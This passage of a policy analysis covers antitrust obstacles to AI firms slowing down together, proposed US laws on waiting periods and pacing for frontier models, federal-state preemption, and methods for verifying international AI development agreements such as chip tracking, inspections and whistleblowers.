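| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Yes, on its lead over them | Readers of its risk reports, in part | Criticism, unless it rewrites the policy first |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators, as far as the company lets them | They may leave and say why |
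| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | Staff; investors, in part | A leak, or a lawsuit if it misled investors |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Largely | Nobody yet | None until someone sets a limit |
| White House Accord | All six signed together | Auditors the companies choose | Criticism, perhaps White House displeasure |

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The companies could give each other firmer assurance by signing a contract to slow down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors' agreements to limit output. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. If AI companies agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers could argue that they had paid more for worse products.

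Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back a hazardous technology. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Nine years earlier, the Justice Department had accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and they settled the case. A court might care that the carmakers were allegedly holding back a safety improvement rather than a hazard, but in both cases competitors agree not to outpace each other.

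Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to ABC News, Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two positions are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without asking anyone. Competitors can also generally lobby together for regulation legally, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1961. Antitrust problems arise when they promise each other to limit their speed.

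A president's approval does not solve the antitrust problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the oil companies no immunity. The signatories of the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They can probably discuss how to test a model for hacking ability, but agreeing on when to train the next model would be much riskier legally.

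Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and protect participants from antitrust claims. But a president who calls efforts to slow AI a conspiracy seems unlikely to use the Act to protect them.

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to exchange the assurances that would help in a stag hunt, which leaves them to take public steps on their own and hope that others copy them. The law also gives a company that does not want to slow down a respectable excuse, though it has never stopped a company from slowing down alone.

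### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a theory of why other companies might copy such steps without an agreement. In a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces push its rivals to adopt it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

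The theory works best for inexpensive practices. Suppose admitting evaluators costs a company $1 million and attracts recruits and customers worth $3 million from rivals that don't admit them. The first company to do so gains $2 million, and the others follow to stop losing recruits and customers. Once they all admit evaluators, no company has an edge, but one that stopped would save $1 million and lose $3 million. The practice therefore survives without an enforcer. No company would start a long pause that cost $10 million for the same benefit.

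Companies have broadly been readier to adopt and keep the less expensive commitments. OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators within days, and all six signatories of the Accord accepted outside auditors. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, which was potentially far more expensive. Its six-week delay fell somewhere between these in expense. In a post on the same day, OpenAI gave perplexity figures and called for standards but did not announce a matching delay.

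Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but he worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turned down. His main objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He also believes that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate. If he is right, the industry races faster while adopting precautions that may not work.

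Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, though he writes that it can also push others to improve more strongly. He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason for Anthropic not to lead.

Other critics think Anthropic's example also makes the race itself respectable. Albergotti (2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who argued that if a company known for worrying about AI builds it anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

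Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone or wants to go ahead even if everyone else would stop too.

The two men are closer on self-regulation. Amodei wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", and he asked Congress to require every frontier developer to accept evaluators and limits on its pace.

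## Can national law stop the race between companies without worsening the one between states?

A company that delays a model by two months may lose its lead to a domestic rival. If a law makes every American company wait two months, their models come out later but in roughly the same order. A law also spares them the antitrust risk of agreeing on a delay among themselves.

How much a national safety law worsens the race between states depends largely on whether it delays companies or only costs them money. Foreign developers would keep working during a delay. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay. Delaying every American company by two months would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of that size.

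### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's essay proposed five principles for legislation. The first would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that a reluctant company could game the report however it was specified. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and kept a separate policy of its own.

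Under the principle of testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each frontier model and could block it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a similar system, modelled on US aircraft certification. It covered models above a compute threshold and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only for these dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

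Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, so that a company could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

His fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models build their own successors. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a better one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The last principle, pacing, would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model if its capabilities passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

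Assessments, audits and evaluators mainly require money and staff time, so they should do little to help foreign rivals. If testers block a release, the company loses revenue and a foreign competitor may gain its customers, but the company could still use the model for research unless another rule prevented it. Some safety rules would help the United States stay ahead. For example, the June proposal required companies to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and a rival that stole them would catch up almost for free.

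The waiting period and the pacing rule slow AI development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new frontier model has to go through one, but it is still modest because companies can use the previous model in the meantime. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

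Yet if Chinese developers keep up their speed, a wait of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of six to twelve months. That is a large loss for four months, though the wait also gives people time to study each model before developers use it to help build the next.

The pacing rule could take up much more of the American lead, because it has no fixed length. If safety research took eighteen months to meet the standard for the next threshold, American companies would lose their whole lead waiting for it. Congress could suspend the rule whenever a foreign rival came within, say, three months of them, but the law would then have the same weakness as Anthropic's scaling policy, which restricts the company least when the race is closest.

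### Starting the clock

A waiting period also has to be hard to evade. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. A company could begin the waiting period with an early checkpoint and then switch to a much better one when the period ended.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a way to prevent this. The developer would file each checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to help fight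 a model that was already causing damage.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a much stricter rule, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This would remove most of the benefit of falling back on the previous model. It would also reduce the US lead over China further.

### Slowing China to make up the time

Amodei wants to offset the disadvantage of slowing down by holding China back. According to InfoCom, he asked Congress to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

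If tighter controls slowed Chinese developers' progress by 20%, they would fall a further 4.8 months behind over two years, slightly more than the four months lost to a 60-day wait. If the controls slowed them by only 5%, they would fall a further 1.2 months behind, and the waiting period would shorten the American lead overall.

In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. By May, however, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

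### What existing laws require

Among the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order its developer to restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

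But the Commission first has to know about the risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. LawAI suggests this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban. Amodei's June essay describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws.

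Two other California measures deal with the people who check the companies. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. As first drafted, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Amodei rejects this kind of protection and says a company that obeys safety rules should still be liable when its carelessness causes harm.

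| Measure | Main requirement | Can it slow a developer down? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes, by keeping a model off the European market |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Not directly |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Not directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose safety practices | Not directly |
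| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certification of models, standards for auditors | Not directly |

None of these restricts how fast AI research can move. The EU can keep a model out of its market, but a developer could still use that model internally to build the next one.

The fines are also too small to enforce a speed limit. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a company with $60 billion in revenue up to $1.8 billion, but postponing all its profits by 60 days would cost its shareholders about $20 billion, by the method used earlier for Anthropic's six-week delay. If breaking a waiting rule saved the company even a tenth of that, the savings would exceed the fine. A speed limit would need much larger penalties or the power to shut down a training run.

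The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These would let the government track the speed of the process but would not slow it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

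Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

### The same dilemma between Washington and the states

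A state that regulates AI strictly may lose investment to other states, while everyone shares the added safety. Suppose a law costs California's economy 5 units and reduces risk by an amount worth 20 to the whole country. California has about 12% of the population, so it gets 2.4 of the benefit and loses 2.6 overall, although the country gains 15. If every state reasoned this way, none would pass the law. A federal minimum standard would solve the problem, just as a national law solves it for companies.

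The administration and much of the industry want federal law to preempt, or override, state rules. They argue that a strict state ignores the harm to everyone else, since the whole country may lose ground to China if California slows its developers. The states could reply that the federal government, preoccupied with China, is ignoring the risk to their residents.

The US federal government has put pressure on states that regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

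States have since backed down in at least two cases. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

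The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would leave more protective state laws in place. Amodei takes the same position in his essay. But in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft in October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent.

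Companies have a reasonable case for uniform rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small firms. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, replied that a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". He was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division of labour is sensible as long as the federal government actually regulates those risks.

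### Do the rules protect the companies already in front?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other big companies from competition. Newcomers could not afford to comply, and the real target might be open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic on price. The established companies could also cut their enormous spending on new models without fearing that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

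The magazine compares the proposal to the National Recovery Administration, a 1930s New Deal agency that let American industries restrict competition among themselves. It also compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that railway companies demanded. Publishing the rates let every railway see its rivals' prices, so none could secretly undercut the others.

The burden on newcomers depends on which developers the law covers. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is trivial for a developer with $60 billion in revenue, but it is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. The FRONTIER Act therefore applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform that many, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.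 Few start-ups can spend that much on one training run. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), requirements would also vary with the size of the developer. But as chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold will apply to smaller companies unless Congress raises it.

A waiting period would probably help challengers. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it carried on. The cartel argument is stronger against the pacing rule, which could hold every leading company in place for as long as the authorities thought necessary.

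The railway comparison is also a weaker argument against openness than it seems. Openness helps competitors enforce whatever they have agreed on, and the railways had agreed to keep prices high. If AI companies had to show one another that they were testing their models properly, the same kind of openness would benefit the public. Evaluators would still have to avoid passing on information about prices or customers.

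If a regulator finds a danger in a model, a company that sells access to it can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have reason to examine open-weight developers' models more strictly before release. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM, to analyse the attack on its systems in July, after the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work. Strict rules could deprive defenders of a useful tool, although a threshold based on danger would exempt most open-weight models.

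Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries less about regulation than about who designs it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but he also believes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that bank supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

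The legal requirement Amodei calls for would partly address Karpf's objection, since a government could set the evaluators' pay and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. Officials could still come to share the industry's outlook, as Crowe warned in his reply to Hardin. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

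Karpf and The American Conservative both accuse Amodei of serving Anthropic's interests, but Karpf wants the government to take charge, while the magazine fears that government rules will create the cartel. Other critics think the rules would do too little. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project wrote that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. A regulator could therefore give dangerous development "a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. If they are right, one advantage of a fixed waiting period over case-by-case approval is that it slows companies even when testers miss something.

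### Rules as the price of entry

A country with a large market can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Companies often follow European rules everywhere because making a separate product for Europe costs more, a wider pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

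A foreign company will comply with a country's rules if access to that country's market is worth more than compliance costs. Suppose a Chinese developer makes a profit of 25 in the United States. It would accept American safety tests that cost it 2. But if a rule requiring it to wait would cost it 40 by letting rivals at home get ahead, it would leave the American market. Market access is therefore more useful for enforcing tests and audits than for slowing a race.

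Companies can also withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to offer some of its new AI models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But a rule about how a company trains a model is harder to confine to one market than a rule about what the product does. A developer can disable a feature for European customers, but it can't make a model comply after training it without the required wait. A foreign company that accepted a waiting rule to enter a market would therefore have to follow the rule at home too.

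The United States may have more leverage over Chinese developers than Amodei's proposal uses. Freedom Bunker observes that his law would bind only American companies, while American businesses now depend on Chinese open-weight models that are up to 30 times cheaper. Congress could ban American cloud companies from hosting any powerful model that had not passed the required tests. Individuals could still download the weights, but few could run a frontier model on their own equipment.

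This would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to take the tests. That reason would be weaker for open-weight developers, who earn little from people who use their models for free, and it would not apply to a Chinese military laboratory, which has no American customers.

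## Can compliance be checked across borders?

A government can make its own companies slow down, but it cannot easily tell whether a rival government has done the same. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even a pause that suited both states could fail for this reason.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how quickly a state has to notice cheating. As in the first example with two developers, each state gets 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races while the other holds back gets 5. Suppose one state cheats, the other notices after *L* periods, and both race from then on. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one's, so a payoff two periods away has weight *d*², and so on. A state has a low *d* if it is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

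Getting 3 in every period is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating brings 5 in each of the first *L* periods and 1 in every period after that. This is the same as getting 5 forever and losing 4 in each period after discovery, so it is worth (5 − 4*d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᴸ, which means

*d*ᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Payoffs at the moment of discovery must still count at least half as much as payoffs today. This means *d* must be at least 0.5 if the other state notices the violation after one period, 0.84 after four, and 0.94 after twelve.

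Suppose each period is a month, and a state discounts the future only because the contest might end. If the contest has a 5% chance of ending each month, cooperation survives a delay of up to 13 months. If the chance is 20%, the limit is three months.

The time it takes to find a breach may also depend on chance. If monitors have a chance *q* of finding it in each period, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). A 10% chance per month is enough to deter a government whose *d* is at least 0.91, so even patchy monitoring can deter a patient government.

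### When a short lead could be decisive

All of this assumes that the other state can still punish the cheater. If a few months of secret work brought a permanent advantage, the cheater would get 5 in every later period, which is better than the 3 from complying, however patient the state is. To deter cheating, monitors would need at least a 50% chance of finding the breach before the advantage became permanent, assuming the same payoffs and ignoring what the cheater gains before discovery.

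*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a country might have to respond if another secretly breaks an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, one country starts six months ahead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If both pause and the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. The leader has to discover the breach and restart within that time.

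But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower broke it, the faster it could catch up. After a year of pausing, catching up could take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Monitors who needed ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that wanted protection as well as deterrence would have to pay for better monitoring. Deterrence also becomes more expensive as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting.

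A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan assumes that merely overtaking a paused leader is decisive, perhaps because the follower could use its temporary lead as a weapon. The danger is smaller if the decisive step is being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still builds such AI first.

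### What there is to check

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to confirm independently such things as how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits the task into four questions: whether a data centre did the work its owner declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the data centre also did undeclared work, and whether there are any hidden data centres.

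A government that wants to cheat will choose the method that monitors are worst at detecting. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, it will build a hidden site, and the whole system will have only a 30% chance of catching it.

| Method | What it can reveal | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | New chips that never reach a declared site | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | Who owns the chips and where they are |
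| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres, including unfinished ones | States can use both now | Few, as other states can already watch from space |
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip has used | Partly available, but open to hacking | Models and data, if the security fails |
| Taps and sensors beside chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Needs more research and testing | The same, plus the risk of hidden spying devices |
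| On-site inspection | Tampering, missing chips, hidden rooms | Long established in nuclear arms control | Whatever inspectors can see |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Could start quickly | Whatever staff disclose |

### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to account for than algorithms or data because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

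Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with an intelligence service could probably find more.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about 0.05% of the world's chips. A register that missed 0.1% of chips would therefore leave enough unregistered chips for two sites of that size.

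At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a site would need about nine and a half months to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers use far more chips and would finish much sooner. A hidden site near the limit of detection would therefore be a slow way to compete with them, but it could still reach the threshold if monitors took a year to find it.

Declaring where the chips are could help an enemy attack them. Baker and colleagues point out that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

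### Seeing what the chips are doing

After monitors find a data centre, they still have to learn what its chips are doing. Its pattern of power use can help distinguish training a model from serving customers, but is too coarse to show whether a training run follows detailed rules.

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer reports the code and data it used and saves intermediate results. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments on its own trusted chips to see whether the results roughly match. If 5% of the segments are false, checking 50 gives a 92% chance of finding at least one, but if only 1% are false, the chance falls to about 40%. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake segments that pass, so the verifier would need further tests.

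Re-running the declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else. Sensors could help detect whether the chips used more power or time than the declared work needed, but these measurements would be imprecise. If the error were 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could do undeclared work equivalent to that of 5,000 chips unnoticed.

Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the data the declared work should produce. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for collecting raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute. The method would not detect undeclared chips.

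AI chips could provide the most evidence about compliance. Some leading ones already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test AI models confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. A chip could also sign a certificate recording which code and data it had used to produce a model.

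A hostile state would have the time and money to look for flaws in these features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers can fix some flaws through software, but they usually have to replace the chip if the flaw is in its hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips that the other side had designed or made.

The models and methods that monitors want to check are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also threaten a state's security.

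*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. While a company's chips run, the hardware would record short codes that commit the company to the exact data the chips used without revealing it. The company would later send the encrypted data to the centre, which would check it against the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The report does not claim that anyone could build this securely today.

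### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms, and check that nobody has tampered with cameras or sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already verifies building designs and uses tamper-evident cameras. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips next to sensitive military equipment, because inspectors would then need access to both.

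Inspectors are central to a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 to gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access at first, aided by cameras, sensors and the re-running of declared work. Owners would have to turn off any hardware whose activity the inspectors could not verify, and the inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one would gather the chips together.

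The MIRI plan depends least on unfinished technology, since a chip without power cannot train anything. It is also severe, because companies might have to leave expensive chips idle if the monitoring wasn't good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the plan technically sufficient for the chips under its control, but they do not assess commercial, legal or political objections.

Anyone running a secret project must also hide the breach from the people working on it or keep them quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance per year of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 94%, compared with 18% for a project of 20 people.

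The calculation is probably too optimistic. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and someone who exposed a state project could face prison. AI systems may also do more of the research, leaving fewer people who could reveal it. Interviews can help even when staff do not mean to reveal anything, because people hiding a breach may contradict one another. An embedded evaluator could also be a witness, but only if the host government allowed one in.

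In a RAND paper, Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about relying on staff, and would use them mainly to back up other methods. Baker and colleagues also describe the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear, so the six layers should not be treated as equally strong. Even so, a state that secretly altered its chips would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the work.

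### Time and money

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. Designing, building and installing monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

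International proposals rely on tools such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these tools "do not yet exist at governance grade".

Neither RAND nor the Oxford Martin group estimates the total cost of a verification system. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would cost about $600 billion. Adding devices to existing chips should be much cheaper. If each chip needed $500 of equipment, the total would be about $10 billion, less than 2% of what the chips cost.

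Research has received far less money than that. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025, partly for purposes other than verification. Even the higher total of $14.1 million would buy only about 470 H100 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* counts verification among the tools that the July 2026 employee statement called for.

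Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. The two are hard to separate, because governments have little reason to pay for monitoring equipment until they want an agreement, and may not want one until they know monitoring works. Five years is also a long time if Amodei is right that AI could become extremely dangerous within one year. An agreement made in a hurry would have to rely on satellites, inspectors, interviews and existing chip records, with taps and sensors added later. It could more easily enforce a simple rule, such as keeping certain data centres switched off, than detailed limits on what is trained in them.

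### What could escape detection

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a dangerous project could eventually become small enough to hide. If that number halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in about three and a half years, and satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail before efforts to control known ones, but they find that existing proposals concentrate on known sites.

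States could try to restrict research into better algorithms, but new ideas leave fewer physical traces than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such limits and warns that research on verification could also help those trying to evade them. Small training runs are also hard to monitor. RAND's proposals cover the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and monitoring much smaller projects could intrude on ordinary computer users.

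Verification also cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, although inspectors can watch large data centres for signs that someone is using it. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can keep any capability out of reach forever, but they think verification could give governments time to understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads.

Monitors will sometimes suspect a country that has done nothing wrong. If the chance of a serious false alarm is 5% a year, an agreement that collapses at the first alarm has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even if nobody cheats. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to closer inspections or temporary shutdowns if doubts remain. But these steps take time, which adds to the delay *L* and makes cheating more attractive.

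### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

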